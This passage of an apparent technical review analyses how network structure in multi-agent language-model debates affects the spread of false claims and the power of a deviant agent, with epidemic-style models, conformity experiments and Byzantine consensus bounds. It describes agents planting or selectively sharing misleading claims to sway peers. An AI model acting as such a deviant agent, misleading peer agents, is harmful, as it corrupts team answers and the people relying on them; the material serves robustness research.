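Barkoczi and Galesic (2016), in *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, offer an explanation for the disagreement. They simulated 100 agents for 200 steps and averaged the results over 1,000 repetitions. At each step, an agent looked at the solutions of three others and picked either the highest-scoring one or the most common one. The agent adopted that solution only if it scored higher than the agent's own. Otherwise, the agent changed one digit of its own solution and kept the change if the score improved.

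Slow networks did better when agents picked the highest-scoring solution, as in Lazer and Friedman's simulation, while fast networks did better when agents picked the most common one, as in Mason and Watts's experiment. Copying the best solution makes a group converge quickly, so the group benefits from a network that slows convergence. Looking for the most common solution already slows convergence, and a faster network then helps good solutions spread. Mason and Watts's participants were disproportionately likely to copy a solution that two or three of their neighbours shared, which fits this account, although their exact rule is unknown.

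How agents interact can matter as well. *Copy or collaborate?* (2025) simulated agents with different skills who could either work on a solution together or copy one another. The fully connected group beat a chain once its members collaborated for at least one round before copying.

The clearest human evidence for sparse networks comes from Brackbill and Centola (2020), in *Impact of network structure on collective learning*. They ran 16 competitions in which teams of 10 or 20 data scientists tried to improve statistical models, adopting only solutions that were better than their own. The competitions formed eight pairs, with both teams in a pair working on the same problem. In one team everyone saw everyone else, and in the other each person saw four neighbours. The sparse team found the better solution in all eight pairs. If the networks had made no difference, the probability of this result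 would have been 1 in 256.

The kind of problem may explain some of the variation between these studies. In *Propagation of innovations in networked groups*, Mason, Jones and Goldstone (2008) had people guess numbers and see their own and their neighbours' scores. The best network depended on how much exploration the problem required, and sparser networks seemed to do better on harder searches. Zollman (2025) also concludes, in a survey of this research, that there is no simple relationship between a network's structure and what its members come to believe.

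### A biased member reverses the result

So far, every agent has reported its results honestly, and the only danger has been bad luck. Bad luck evens out if someone keeps testing, but a biased member's reports continue to favor the same conclusion however long the group waits.

In 2015, Holman and Bruner added biased agents to Bala and Goyal's model. These agents try only to win the others over to their own view. Rosenstock and colleagues report that, with these agents present, more connected networks were more successful than less connected ones, the reverse of the Zollman effect.

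A small calculation shows one way this can happen. Suppose five honest agents are all testing a new treatment with a success rate of 0.51, and a sixth tells each of them every round that it had only 460 successes in 1,000 attempts. The effects of separate results add up when they are measured as changes in the logarithm of the odds. On average, an honest result adds 0.8 to the log odds that the new treatment is better, and the biased report subtracts 3.2.

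If the honest agents form a ring among themselves, each sees three honest results per round, including its own. Its log odds change by 3 × 0.8 − 3.2 = −0.8, so its belief in the better treatment tends to fall. If the honest agents all read one another, each sees five honest results, and the change is 5 × 0.8 − 3.2 = +0.8, so that belief tends to rise. This assumes that the biased agent reaches everybody in both cases and that nobody learns to distrust it. Removing the biased agent's links would also help, but a designer who does not know which agent is biased cannot remove only those links.

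A member can also mislead others without inventing anything. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2020) models a propagandist, based on the tobacco industry, who shares real findings selectively. In the example above, with a success rate of 0.51, about a quarter of honest batches of 1,000 attempts have fewer than 500 successes. Those batches average about 490, so each one subtracts about 0.8 from the log odds and cancels an average honest result. Someone who collects enough batches and shares only the unlucky ones can outweigh several honest researchers, even though every report is true. Links between honest agents help here too, because a reader needs more honest results than selected ones each round to move toward the truth.

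The argument that sparse communication protects a group against bad luck therefore doesn't show that it protects against a deviant agent. In Zollman's model, the links that a ring removes would have carried honest but misleading results. If the group has a biased member, some of those links would have carried the evidence that the others needed to resist its influence.

### Debating agents mostly reread the same question

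Zollman's researchers run new experiments in every round, whereas later rounds in the benchmark debates described so far add only what other agents have written about the same question. An agent on a ring may hold out longer against a wrong majority, but it gets no new results in that time to prove it right. It has to find a better argument or read one. This may be why longer disagreement in sparse debates has not reliably led to better answers.

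Language-model agents also make different kinds of mistakes from researchers. One researcher's unlucky experiment doesn't make another researcher's experiment more likely to mislead, so pooling enough results removes the error. But copies of the same language model can misread a question in the same way, so asking more of them or waiting longer may only repeat the mistake.

Debating agents have one advantage over Zollman's researchers, who cannot return to the new treatment once they have all abandoned it. An agent that has dropped the right answer still has the question and can work the answer out again.

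The search experiments also differ from debate in that their participants can see a score. In Barkoczi and Galesic's simulations, an agent that looks for the most common solution still rejects that solution if it scores worse than the agent's own. Agents working on a mathematics benchmark have no score to check against, yet those that Bertalanič and Fortuna tested usually followed the majority. The finding that fast networks suit groups that follow the majority may therefore not apply to these agents.

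The comparison with scientists is closer when agents can run their own tests. Suppose a team must choose the faster of two programs, and each agent times only the one it currently prefers. If the timings are noisy and the programs are almost equally fast, a few slow runs could make a fully connected team permanently abandon the faster program. A sparse team would be more likely to still have an agent timing that program, as would a fully connected team that told one agent to keep testing both.

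## How much does removing links slow the spread of a false claim?

How much removing links slows a false claim depends on how strongly the remaining links carry it. If each carries the claim as strongly as before, halving every agent's number of neighbours halves the early spread. If each agent has a fixed amount of influence to divide among its readers, removing links does not change the early spread. Niu and colleagues derive both results from a mathematical model that uses ideas from epidemic theory. Measurements on language models fall between these two cases. They also suggest that agents seldom drop a false claim once they adopt it. If so, a sparse network delays the claim more than it stops it.

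### Four states and the rates between them

The model covers one false claim. At any moment each agent is in one of four states, and an observer can tell which one by reading the agent's messages.

| State | What the agent's messages show | Ways out of the state |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | Neither the claim nor a stored reason to reject it | Reads the claim from an asserting neighbour, or checks the facts in advance (rate v) |
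| Received | The agent has read the claim but has not repeated it | Adopts the claim (rate a) or rejects it (rate r) |
| Asserted | The agent states the claim, relies on it or passes it on as true | Drops the claim and rejects it (rate c) |
| Rejected | The agent has explicitly rejected the claim and still has the evidence against it | Loses that evidence (rate f) and returns to the first state |

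A rate is the average number of times something would happen per unit of time, so an agent that drops the claim at rate c = 2 keeps asserting it for half a unit of time on average.

In the ring of six agents from the gem problem, A insists on 225. B and F enter the second state when they read A's answer. If B adopts 225, it enters the third state and exposes C to it. If F reworks the sum and finds the mistake, it goes straight to the fourth state without repeating the claim.

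### The early-spread factor

Suppose every agent has k neighbours and one agent has just begun to assert the claim. To model the spread, we need to know how many others this agent will convert before it stops.

The agent asserts the claim for an average time of 1/c. If it sends the claim along each link m times per unit of time, each neighbour receives it t = m/c times on average, where t is the exposure per link. The agent therefore causes an average of tk exposures across its k neighbours.

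Not every exposure leads to adoption. An agent that has received the claim adopts it if adoption happens before rejection, which has probability a/(a + r). Some agents are also immune at the time, because they checked the facts earlier and still have the result. In the long run, a share f/(v + f) of agents lack this protection. The chance that an exposure leads to adoption is therefore

q = f/(v + f) × a/(a + r)

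and the expected number of agents that one asserting agent converts is

R = qtk

Each of those agents converts R others, so the expected number of new adopters is R in the first generation, R² in the second and R³ in the third. If R is below 1, the claim dies out early. With R = 0.5, for example, the number of new adopters halves each generation, and the claim reaches about two agents in total, including the one that started it. With R = 2, the number doubles each generation until the claim begins to run out of new agents.

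For example, let q = 1/3 and t = 0.12. Then R = 0.04k, so the claim dies out if agents have at most 24 neighbours. This limit falls to 12 if q = 2/3 and rises to 49 if q = 1/6. In a team of 32, each agent has at most 31 neighbours, so with q = 1/6 the claim would die out even in the complete graph, and there would be no need to remove links.

R depends on how long an agent asserts a false claim (t) as well as on links. If agents drop false claims twice as fast, they halve t and therefore R. This gives a team the same early containment as removing half its links, while keeping all of them.

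The formula also overstates the spread in very sparse networks. It assumes an agent can convert all k of its neighbours, although one of them has usually just passed it the claim. On a ring, an agent that adopted the claim from one neighbour can convert only the other.

### Networks with hubs

When agents have different numbers of neighbours, the spectral radius of the network takes the place of k. To see what this number is, write the network as a table A with a 1 wherever one agent reads another and a 0 everywhere else. The spectral radius, ρ(A), is the largest eigenvalue of that table in absolute size. It has a concrete meaning: give every agent the number 1, replace each agent's number with the sum of its neighbours' numbers, and repeat. In the long run, the numbers grow by an average factor of ρ(A) per step. If everyone has k neighbours, that factor is k. The general formula is

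R = qtρ(A)

If agents also differ in how readily they adopt or drop the claim, each entry in the table is instead the expected number of times one agent's assertions would convert another, and R is the table's spectral radius.

For the six-agent networks introduced earlier, the values are as follows.

| Six agents in a | Links | Spectral radius | The claim dies out if qt is below |
|---|---|---|---|
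| Complete graph | 15 | 5 | 0.20 |
| Wheel | 10 | 3.45 | 0.29 |
| Star | 5 | 2.24 | 0.45 |
| Ring | 6 | 2 | 0.50 |
| Chain | 5 | 1.80 | 0.55 |

Replacing the complete graph with the ring removes 60% of the links and lowers R by 60%. The star has fewer links than the ring but a higher R, because its hub receives the claim from any outer agent and sends it to all the others. A designer who wants containment should therefore consider hubs as well as the number of links.

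### When each sender has a fixed budget

So far, an agent with more neighbours has caused more exposures in total. Suppose instead that each asserting agent can cause only b exposures, however many neighbours it has, and divides them equally. The exposure per link is then t = b/k, and

R = q × (b/k) × k = qb

Removing links does not slow the early spread of a false claim, because each remaining link becomes proportionally stronger. Niu and colleagues prove that this holds for every network in which each agent has at least one recipient, with or without hubs.

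Both results have a precedent in epidemiology. Gómez, Arenas and colleagues (2009), in *Discrete-time Markov chain approach to contact-based disease spreading in complex networks*, compared epidemics in which each infected person contacts every neighbour at each step with epidemics in which they contact only one. The infection rate needed for an epidemic depends on the network's spectral radius if people contact every neighbour, but is the same in every network if they contact one at a time.

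Their model also covers the cases in between. If an infected person picks a neighbour at random twice per step, possibly the same one both times, they contact an average of 1.5 different neighbours if they have two and 1.8 if they have five. Moving six agents from the complete graph to the ring would then lower R by a sixth instead of by 60%.

### Simulated outbreaks

R describes averages at the start of an outbreak, but in a small team chance can change the outcome. Niu and colleagues therefore simulated the random process for 32 agents, using seven degrees from 8 to 30, three values of q and both assumptions about exposure. They ran each of the 42 combinations 500 times, for a total of 21,000 runs, and counted a run as an outbreak if at least seven agents asserted the claim at some point. The next table gives results for a fixed exposure of 0.12 per link.

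| Chance of adoption, q | Neighbours | R | Runs with an outbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 16 | 0.64 | 4.6% |
| 1/3 | 30 | 1.20 | 19.6% |
| 2/3 | 16 | 1.28 | 26.6% |
| 2/3 | 30 | 2.40 | 58.4% |

Cutting each agent's neighbours from 30 to 16 prevented about three-quarters of the outbreaks when it brought R below 1, and a little over half when R stayed above 1. There was no abrupt change at R = 1. Some claims with R below 1 still reached seven agents, and many with R above 1 died out by chance.

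With a fixed sender budget of b = 1.8 and q = 2/3, R was 1.2 at every degree, but the share of runs with outbreaks varied with degree, from 15.8% to 28.2%. A network can therefore affect how far a claim spreads without changing R. The simulated agents followed the model's own rules, so these runs test how well R predicts outbreaks under those rules, not whether language models follow them.

### Which case do debates resemble?

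In an ordinary debate, every neighbour's prompt contains the agent's whole answer, whether the agent has two readers or five. In terms of delivery, debate therefore has fixed exposure per link. A fixed sender budget would better describe an agent that may write to only one colleague per round.

Receiving more messages may not increase their combined influence proportionally, however, because a reader may give less weight to each. Fukushima (2026) measured this in *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding*, using 31,824 separate queries to Llama-3.1-8B. Each query asked for a judgement on a climate claim after a random mixture of messages for and against it. The weight of a single message fell roughly in proportion to 1/(1 + 0.9k), where k is the number of messages in the prompt. By this formula, five messages together have only 27% more weight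 than two. Another formula, which fitted equally well, gives 64%. If every message kept its full weight, the increase would be 150%.

In *From Spark to Fire* (2026), Xie, Zhu and colleagues gave one of five agents a meaningless codeword and tracked which others repeated it over five rounds. They fitted a model of spread to the results and estimated that the chance of transmission per link was 0.92 in a one-way chain, where each agent read at most one other, and 0.37 on the complete graph, where each read all four others.

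*Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Jamshidi, 2026) tested six agents built on three different models over five rounds on 1,317 factual questions, while an attacker planted false claims. Its reproduction number is the sum of the adoption probabilities on an agent's incoming links, averaged over agents. This number was 0.86 on the ring, where each agent has two incoming links, and 1.13 on the complete graph, where each has five. That is 0.43 per link on the ring and 0.23 on the complete graph.

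| Setting | Messages each agent reads | Increase in total influence | Increase if messages kept their full weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgements on climate claims | 2 to 5 | 27% or 64% | 150% |
| Repeating a codeword | 1 to 4 | 61% | 300% |
| Factual questions under attack | 2 to 5 | 31% | 150% |

The percentages measure different quantities, so they are not strictly comparable. In all three settings, though, total influence rose with the number of links, but much less than it would have if exposure per link were fixed. Removing links from a debate should therefore slow a false claim, though by much less than R = qtk implies.

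In Jamshidi's experiments, false statements made up 12.6% of the agents' claims on the complete graph and 9.1% on the ring, and accuracy was 80.8% and 84.2%. The ring therefore had a real but moderate benefit. The reproduction number deserves less trust as a threshold, because the share of false statements on the ring grew by 18% between the first round and the last even though the number was below 1. Jamshidi reports a larger difference in "cascade size", 2.1 on the ring and 4.8 on the complete graph, but does not define the term, and some values elsewhere in the paper are above six, the number of agents in the main experiments.

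### The experiment with grok-4.3

Niu and colleagues also tested their model with six copies of grok-4.3, a language model from xAI. They arranged the agents in a ring, in a network where each had four neighbours, and in a complete graph. Each of the 36 tasks was a question with two possible answers. The questions were invented, so the agents could not know the answers from training.

Each agent had a private source that gave the right answer, with a stated reliability of 0.74, 0.78, 0.80, 0.82, 0.86 or 0.90. One agent, the seed, asserted the wrong answer. Its neighbours saw this as a report with a stated reliability of 0.80 and could give either answer or say they were unsure. Any agent that gave the wrong answer then passed it to its neighbours, again with a stated reliability of 0.80. Each agent decided only once, when the claim first reached it.

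| | Ring | Four neighbours | Complete graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours that adopted the claim directly from the seed, average over 36 tasks | 0.667 | 1.333 | 1.667 |
| Share of those neighbours that adopted it | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Share of the five other agents that ever adopted it, average over 12 tasks | 0.200 | 0.333 | 0.333 |

Additional links exposed more agents to the claim but did not change how likely each exposed agent was to adopt it. The formula R = qtk predicts this pattern when q = 1/3 and t = 1.

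It is also the only pattern that the experiment could have produced if the agents followed the stated reliabilities, and they did so in all 420 decisions. They adopted the false claim when their own source was rated 0.74 or 0.78, said they were unsure at 0.80, and kept the right answer at higher ratings. Because the researchers rotated the six ratings evenly through all the positions, exactly a third of the seed's neighbours had one of the two ratings that led to adoption in every network. The experiment confirms that more links mean more exposure when agents follow such a rule. It doesn't show how persuasive a false argument is, or whether an agent resists better when it reads several honest answers alongside the false one.

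Final reach has a similar explanation. At most two of the five other agents could ever adopt the claim, and both denser networks always exposed every agent that could. The highest possible average was therefore 0.333. The ring contained the claim better because in four of the 12 tasks both of the seed's neighbours had sources rated 0.80 or higher. Neither neighbour repeated the claim, so it never reached the two agents that would have believed it.

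### Adoption depends on the claim and on the crowd

The formula for R uses a single value of q, but in practice the chance of adoption varies with the wording of a claim, which makes thresholds hard to predict. Before running any groups, Fukushima predicted from the measurements on single agents that groups of 32 would no longer settle on a wrong answer once each agent read fewer than 6.4 of the others on average.

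The prediction failed in 1,414 group discussions. In groups where at most a quarter of the agents began with the right answer, the share that reached a wrong consensus fell from 98% to 75% as the average number of messages read dropped from about ten to fewer than four. The predicted fall was to below 20%. The prediction weighted the messages correctly but misjudged the agents' leanings before they had read anything. Llama-3.1-8B tended to agree with whatever a claim asserted, and its leanings were less favourable to the right answer on the test claims than on the claims used for calibration. When Fukushima reworded the false claims to deny what they had asserted, the groups agreed with the reworded versions too. With a different model, Qwen3-8B, and separate measurements for each claim, the same method correctly predicted the type of outcome in 15 of 16 conditions.

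The chance that an agent adopts a claim also depends on how many others already believe it. In *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026) told a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, how many of its ten peers had accepted a forecast of the next day's temperature in Boston. The chance of adoption stayed low for the first few endorsements, climbed steeply and then levelled off. A plausible forecast needed endorsements from three expert peers, or more than nine unreliable ones, to reach a 50% chance of adoption.

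This affects which links to remove. Banerjee and Moghaddas placed 30 such agents in networks that had the same average number of neighbours but were arranged differently. Borderline claims ended up with 67% of the agents on average in clustered networks, where an agent's neighbours tend to be neighbours of one another, and 43% in nearly random networks. R = qtk would be about the same for both. But an agent in a cluster is likely to hear the claim from several neighbours at once, which has a disproportionately large effect when the response is S-shaped. A ring in which each agent reads the two nearest agents on either side is clustered in this way, so it may contain such claims less well than the same number of random links.

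### If agents seldom drop the claim

The threshold at R = 1 exists only because agents eventually stop asserting the claim. If they never stop, exposure per link grows without limit, and R is above 1 in any network with two-way links.

There is evidence that this is close to the truth. In the model that Xie and colleagues fitted to their codeword experiment, the threshold for early growth is βρ(A) > δ, where β is the chance of transmission per link in each round and δ is the chance that an agent drops the item. They estimated δ at between 0 and 0.025. On a star of five agents, βρ(A) was 1.34 and δ was zero. Agents have no reason to reject a meaningless codeword, so this test probably understates how often they would drop a false statement. But in the false-belief study by Yu and colleagues, where agents could search for evidence, acceptance barely declined after the fabricators stopped taking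 part. The network did affect how quickly claims spread across different families of models in that study.

Sparse communication can still slow the spread of a claim when there is no recovery (δ = 0). In Xie and colleagues' model, the number of asserting agents initially grows by a factor of 1 − δ + βρ(A) per round. With δ = 0 and β = 0.2, this factor is 2 on a complete graph of six agents and 1.4 on a ring, so the number doubles in one round on the complete graph and in about two on the ring. That delay could change the result of a vote taken after two or three rounds of debate, but it would matter much less in a team that works together for days.

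One-way networks are an exception to the threshold, and claims can still spread widely in them. A one-way chain has a spectral radius of zero because nothing an agent sends can come back to it, so the formula predicts that any claim will die out. In the codeword experiment, however, the item reached 92% of the agents in such a chain by the last round. A claim in a one-way chain stops only when an agent fails to repeat it or when the claim reaches the last agent.

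### Corrections do not travel in this model

The model's largest gap is that agents that reject the false claim don't share their evidence, so only agents asserting the claim affect the others. Removing a link can therefore never raise R when exposure per link is fixed. Niu and colleagues account for the benefits of communication only in a separate calculation of the minimum number of neighbours needed for a reliable majority vote. In the grok-4.3 experiment, too, agents that kept the right answer sent nothing.

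In a debate, agents with the right answer send messages too. El, Paeng and colleagues (2026), in *Physics of Agents*, studied about 10,000 groups, most of them with 32 agents that exchanged messages for eight rounds. On mathematics problems, groups that began with a wrong majority switched to the right answer more often than groups that began with a right majority switched to a wrong one. El and colleagues attribute this to a stronger pull from agents that hold the right answer. Fukushima reanalysed their data and also found that right messages influenced other agents, but only about as much as wrong messages did, and that the advantage came from the agents' own leanings.

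Including honest neighbours' messages could reverse the effect of density on R. Suppose these messages make an agent drop the false claim at a rate proportional to its number of neighbours, k. Doubling k would then halve t, the time an agent spends asserting the claim, so R = qtk would stay the same. If the messages also made exposed agents more likely to reject the claim in the first place, q would fall as well, and adding links would lower R.

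## When does a sparse network give a deviant agent more power over its neighbours?

A deviant agent reaches fewer agents in a sparse network, but it supplies more of what each of them reads. It can do more harm overall than in a dense network if the honest agents are usually right, because agents with more neighbours would read enough right answers to outvote the false one. It can also do more harm if its neighbours read so few other agents that nobody contradicts it.

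### A larger share of what fewer agents read

Suppose again that A is the deviant agent on a ring of six. B and F each read two answers, one of them A's, so A supplies half of what they read. On the complete graph, all five honest agents read A's answer, but each also reads four others, so A supplies only a fifth of what each one reads.

If every agent has k neighbours, the deviant agent reaches k agents and supplies 1/k of what each one reads. These shares add up to k × 1/k = 1 at every density. With fewer links, the deviant agent reaches fewer agents but supplies a larger share of what each one reads.

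How much this matters depends on how agents respond to the share. Let g(s) be the chance that an agent gives up a right answer when a share s of its peers assert the same false one. If the other peers are all right, the deviant agent can expect to mislead

k × g(1/k)

agents directly. If g rises in proportion to s, this number is the same for every k. If doubling the share more than doubles the chance, the deviant agent misleads more agents when they have fewer neighbours. The ring does worse than the complete graph if g(1/2) is more than 2.5 times g(1/5).

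### One vote on a yes-or-no question

A simple case shows both effects. Each of five honest agents is independently right with probability p, and the deviant agent is always wrong. Each honest agent then takes one majority vote over its own answer and its neighbours' answers, breaking ties with a fair coin. In the comparison case, a sixth honest agent replaces the deviant agent.

On the ring, each vote has three answers. An agent with two honest neighbours is right if at least two of the three answers are right, which has probability 3p² − 2p³, or 0.896 when p = 0.8. B and F each have one answer that is certainly wrong, so they need both of the others to be right. This has probability p² = 0.64, lower than the 0.8 each would have alone. The other three honest agents are unaffected, and mean honest accuracy falls to (2 × 0.64 + 3 × 0.896)/5 = 0.794.

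On the complete graph, every agent takes a majority vote over the same six answers. If all six agents are honest, accuracy is 0.942. With one deviant agent, the right answer wins if at least four of the five honest agents start with it (probability 0.737) and ties if exactly three do (probability 0.205). Accuracy is therefore 0.737 + 0.205/2 = 0.840.

The mean loss is 0.102 in both networks. On the complete graph all five agents share it equally, whereas on the ring it falls entirely on B and F, who lose 0.256 each. The general formulas are:

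- **Ring:** loss = 0.8p²(1 − p)
- **Complete graph:** loss = 5p³(1 − p)²

The two losses are equal when p(1 − p) = 0.16, which gives p = 0.8. The ring loses less when p is between 0.5 and 0.8, and the complete graph loses less when p is above 0.8.

| Accuracy alone, p | Ring, without and with the deviant agent | Loss | Complete graph, without and with | Loss | B and F on the ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
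| 0.6 | 0.648, 0.533 | 0.115 | 0.683, 0.510 | 0.173 | 0.36 |
| 0.7 | 0.784, 0.666 | 0.118 | 0.837, 0.683 | 0.154 | 0.49 |
| 0.8 | 0.896, 0.794 | 0.102 | 0.942, 0.840 | 0.102 | 0.64 |
| 0.9 | 0.972, 0.907 | 0.065 | 0.991, 0.955 | 0.036 | 0.81 |

At p = 0.7, the deviant agent lowers accuracy less on the ring than on the complete graph, but the ring's agents are still less accurate because they had less to gain from one another. With the deviant agent present, the complete graph is more accurate whenever p is above about 0.66.

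If all six agents vote again after this exchange at p = 0.8, the team's answer is right 80.9% of the time on the ring and 80.8% on the complete graph. If they had voted on their first answers instead, it would have been right 84.0% of the time. On the complete graph, honest agents tend to be wrong at the same time, and a second vote cannot correct that.

The example assumes that agents make mistakes independently. Copies of one model often make the same mistake, and the extra answers on the complete graph are then worth less than the formula implies. The example also stops after one round. In a second round on the ring, C and E would read the answers of B and F, which are right only 64% of the time after the first round. Finally, the agents only count answers, so a persuasive false claim has no more effect than an unpersuasive one.

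### Agents with only one neighbour

A deviant's influence is most concentrated on an agent that reads only one other. If that neighbour is deviant, the correct answer can only tie or lose the vote, so the agent's accuracy is p/2, or 0.40 when p = 0.8, compared with 0.80 if the neighbour is honest.

In a star with a deviant hub, all five outer agents read only the deviant agent, and mean honest accuracy is halved. If the deviant agent is an outer agent, only the hub reads it, and the mean loss is 0.02. On a chain, a deviant agent does the most harm when it is next to an end, because the agent at that end reads nobody else. The mean loss is then 0.13, compared with 0.05 if the deviant agent is itself at the end. The star and the chain have the same density, so density is a poor guide to this harm, as it is to how fast a message spreads.

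### How language models respond to the share of wrong peers

Several experiments have measured how a language model's answers change as more of its peers give wrong answers, though models don't simply count votes. These tests use scripted peers, and the model usually responds only once.

In *Not Just RLHF*, Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B multiple-choice questions that it could answer confidently. The prompt also contained arguments from four, five or six other models, some for the right answer and the rest for a single wrong answer. They measured whether the model's internal state had moved closer to the wrong answer than to the right one, which is a proxy for the answer the model would have written.

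When the arguments were part of the user's message, the model moved to the wrong answer on 12.75% of questions if three of four peers were wrong, and on 80.25% if all four were. One correct peer gave similar protection in larger groups, where the model moved to the wrong answer on 16.5% of questions if four of five peers were wrong and on 20.0% if five of six were.

The share of wrong peers had a more gradual effect when the same arguments appeared as if the model had written them itself earlier in the conversation:

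| Share of peers who were wrong | Questions on which the model moved to the wrong answer |
|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0.25% |
| 2/5 | 1.0% |
| 1/2 | 6.5% |
| 3/5 | 33.0% |
| 2/3 | 55.75% |
| 3/4 | 60.25% |
| 4/5 | 71.0% |
| All | about 97% |

The figure for one half was the same with two wrong peers out of four as with three out of six, which suggests that the share of wrong peers mattered more than the number. The figure rises much faster than in proportion to that share. If every other agent is right, these results imply that a deviant agent on the ring would mislead 2 × 0.065 = 0.13 agents on average. On the complete graph, it would mislead only 5 × 0.0025 = 0.0125, even using the figure for a quarter of peers being wrong in place of a fifth. Both numbers are small, but the ring's is about ten times larger.

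If one right answer from a neighbour is enough to protect an agent, the main danger is that all its neighbours are wrong. At p = 0.8, B's two neighbours on the ring are both wrong whenever C is, which has probability 0.2. On the complete graph, B hears no right answer only if all four other honest agents are wrong, which has probability 0.2⁴ = 0.0016.

One agent with the right answer does not protect every model, however. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) tested 12 open-weight models on questions that each model had answered correctly alone. The model then saw seven peers' answers, given as letters without reasons. The table shows how often it adopted the wrong answer, averaged over eight tasks.

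| Wrong peers out of seven | Models up to 4 billion parameters | 7 to 14 billion | 27 billion or more | Up to 4 billion, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 27.8% | 10.4% | 7.1% | 14.3% |
| 6 | 29.2% | 13.5% | 6.0% | 14.7% |
| 5 | 25.2% | 11.5% | 4.3% | 13.7% |
| 4 | 15.2% | 6.0% | 1.3% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 3.5% | 2.9% | 0.3% | 9.9% |

The largest models conformed less with each additional peer that answered correctly. Without reasoning, the smaller models' conformity changed little until the wrong answer had almost lost its majority. Five of the 12 models conformed more with one correct peer than with none, with an increase of 9.6 percentage points for Qwen2.5-7B.

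Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, also found differences between models in groups with six peers. In one test, Llama3-70B's conformity rate fell from 69.9% to 32.6% when the largest group of agreeing peers shrank from six to three. But in another test, Qwen2-72B conformed more when five peers agreed (39.9%) than when all six did (30.0%).

When the smallest models in Soffer and colleagues' study reasoned before answering, their conformity also became nearly proportional to the number of wrong peers. It was 5.5% with two wrong peers, 9.9% with three and 11.5% with four. A deviant agent would therefore mislead about as many of these models on the ring as on the complete graph.

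### The number of wrong peers matters too

The persuasiveness of wrong peers depends on their number as well as their share. In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) show that one wrong peer is not as persuasive as four when an agent reads nobody else. They tested 23 open-weight models on three benchmarks and recorded how often each one replaced a right answer with its peers' answer.

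| What the model read | MMLU, general knowledge | GPQA, graduate-level science | SimpleQA, factual recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong peer | 11.2% | 36.5% | 42.5% |
| A wrong majority and one right peer | 15.3% | 46.0% | 54.9% |
| Four wrong peers | 22.8% | 54.8% | 71.0% |

A wrong majority with one dissenter was more persuasive than a single wrong peer, even though the single peer supplied everything the model had read. So removing links can keep a large false majority from reaching an agent, even though it raises a deviant agent's share of what its neighbours read. This protection matters most on hard questions, where honest agents are often wrong together, and it is one reason the ring can lose less at low p.

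Some of the right answers in these tests were lucky guesses, which models give up easily. Hussain and Nielbo therefore repeated the analysis using only right answers that models had kept when faced with one wrong peer. When faced with four wrong peers, models still gave up 14.7% of those answers on MMLU and 34.4% on GPQA.

The number of peers also affects the latest models. In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) asked six models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, to choose a word to complete a sentence. When one other participant chose a word that the model sometimes used, the model chose that word 22 percentage points more often than before. With ten participants, the increase was 49 points, though most of it appeared with five.

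Words with a very different meaning showed almost no increase, however many participants chose them. The models seem to have weighed how plausible a word was as well as how many others had chosen it. These sentences had no single right answer, so the test measures how peers influence a choice between reasonable options, not how often they make a model abandon a fact.

### How many links can guarantee agreement?

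Average behaviour doesn't show what a determined liar could do. Researchers in distributed computing have worked out which networks let all honest members agree whatever the liars say. Their results depend on a network's connectivity, which is the smallest number of agents whose removal would split the network into separate parts. Connectivity is 1 for a chain and 2 for a ring. Removing agents never splits a complete graph, so by convention its connectivity is n − 1, where n is the number of agents, or 5 for six agents.

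Dolev (1982), in *The Byzantine generals strike again*, proved that a network with f liars can reach agreement if and only if f is less than a third of the number of members and less than half the connectivity. For a network of n members that act in step and have two-way links, Tseng and Vaidya (2012), in *Exact Byzantine Consensus in Directed Graphs*, write these conditions as n ≥ 3f + 1 and connectivity greater than 2f.

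Suppose that D wants to know what A answered on the ring. One report comes through B and C and the other through F and E. If C lies, D receives two different reports and cannot tell which is true. With a third separate route, D would receive two true reports and one false one, and could accept the majority answer. A network with connectivity of at least 2f + 1 has that many separate routes between any two agents that are not directly linked, and f liars can corrupt at most f of them.

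A chain or a ring therefore cannot guarantee agreement against even one liar. The complete graph of six agents can tolerate one liar but not two, because two would be a third of the team. Tolerating one liar requires only connectivity 3, which six agents can achieve with nine links, a density of 3/5.

Agents that lie are harder to tolerate than agents that stop responding. *Fault Tolerance in Networks of Bounded Degree* (Dwork, Peleg and colleagues, 1986) notes that agreement requires connectivity of at least t + 1 even when the t faults are not malicious. A ring meets this condition for one silent agent.

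Adding agents does not help if each still reads only a few others. A network's connectivity cannot exceed the smallest number of neighbours any agent has, since removing all of an agent's neighbours cuts it off. Under Dolev's conditions, a team in which everyone has four neighbours can tolerate at most one liar, however large the team is.

In the full version of their paper, Dwork and colleagues (1988) weakened the goal to "almost-everywhere agreement". They showed that networks with a fixed limit on degree can bring almost all honest members to a common decision. Berman and Garay write in *Fast consensus in networks of bounded degree* that "some exceptions must be allowed". The few honest members left out are effectively lost to the liars, much as B and F bear the whole loss in the example above.

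### Ignoring the most extreme answers

Tracing messages along separate routes is demanding, and the known methods that work at Dolev's limit usually require every member to know the whole network. Zhang and Sundaram (2011), in *Robustness of Information Diffusion Algorithms to Locally Bounded Adversaries*, studied a simpler rule that each agent can follow using only its neighbours' messages. It applies when answers are numbers, such as estimates, and when each honest agent has at most f malicious neighbours:

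1. Collect the neighbours' current numbers.
2. Discard the f largest of those above your own number, or all of them if there are fewer than f.
3. Do the same with the smallest of those below it.
4. Replace your number with a weighted average of your own and those that remain.

If the honest agents reach agreement under this rule, the result must lie within the range of their own starting numbers, whatever the malicious agents send. The hard part is reaching agreement, because each agent may also discard honest answers.

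Suppose that six honest agents form a ring with f = 1, where A, B and C hold 225 and D, E and F hold 595. A reads 225 from B and 595 from F, discards F's number as too large, and stays at 225. The other agents at the boundary between the two groups also discard the number from the other group, so no agent ever changes its number.

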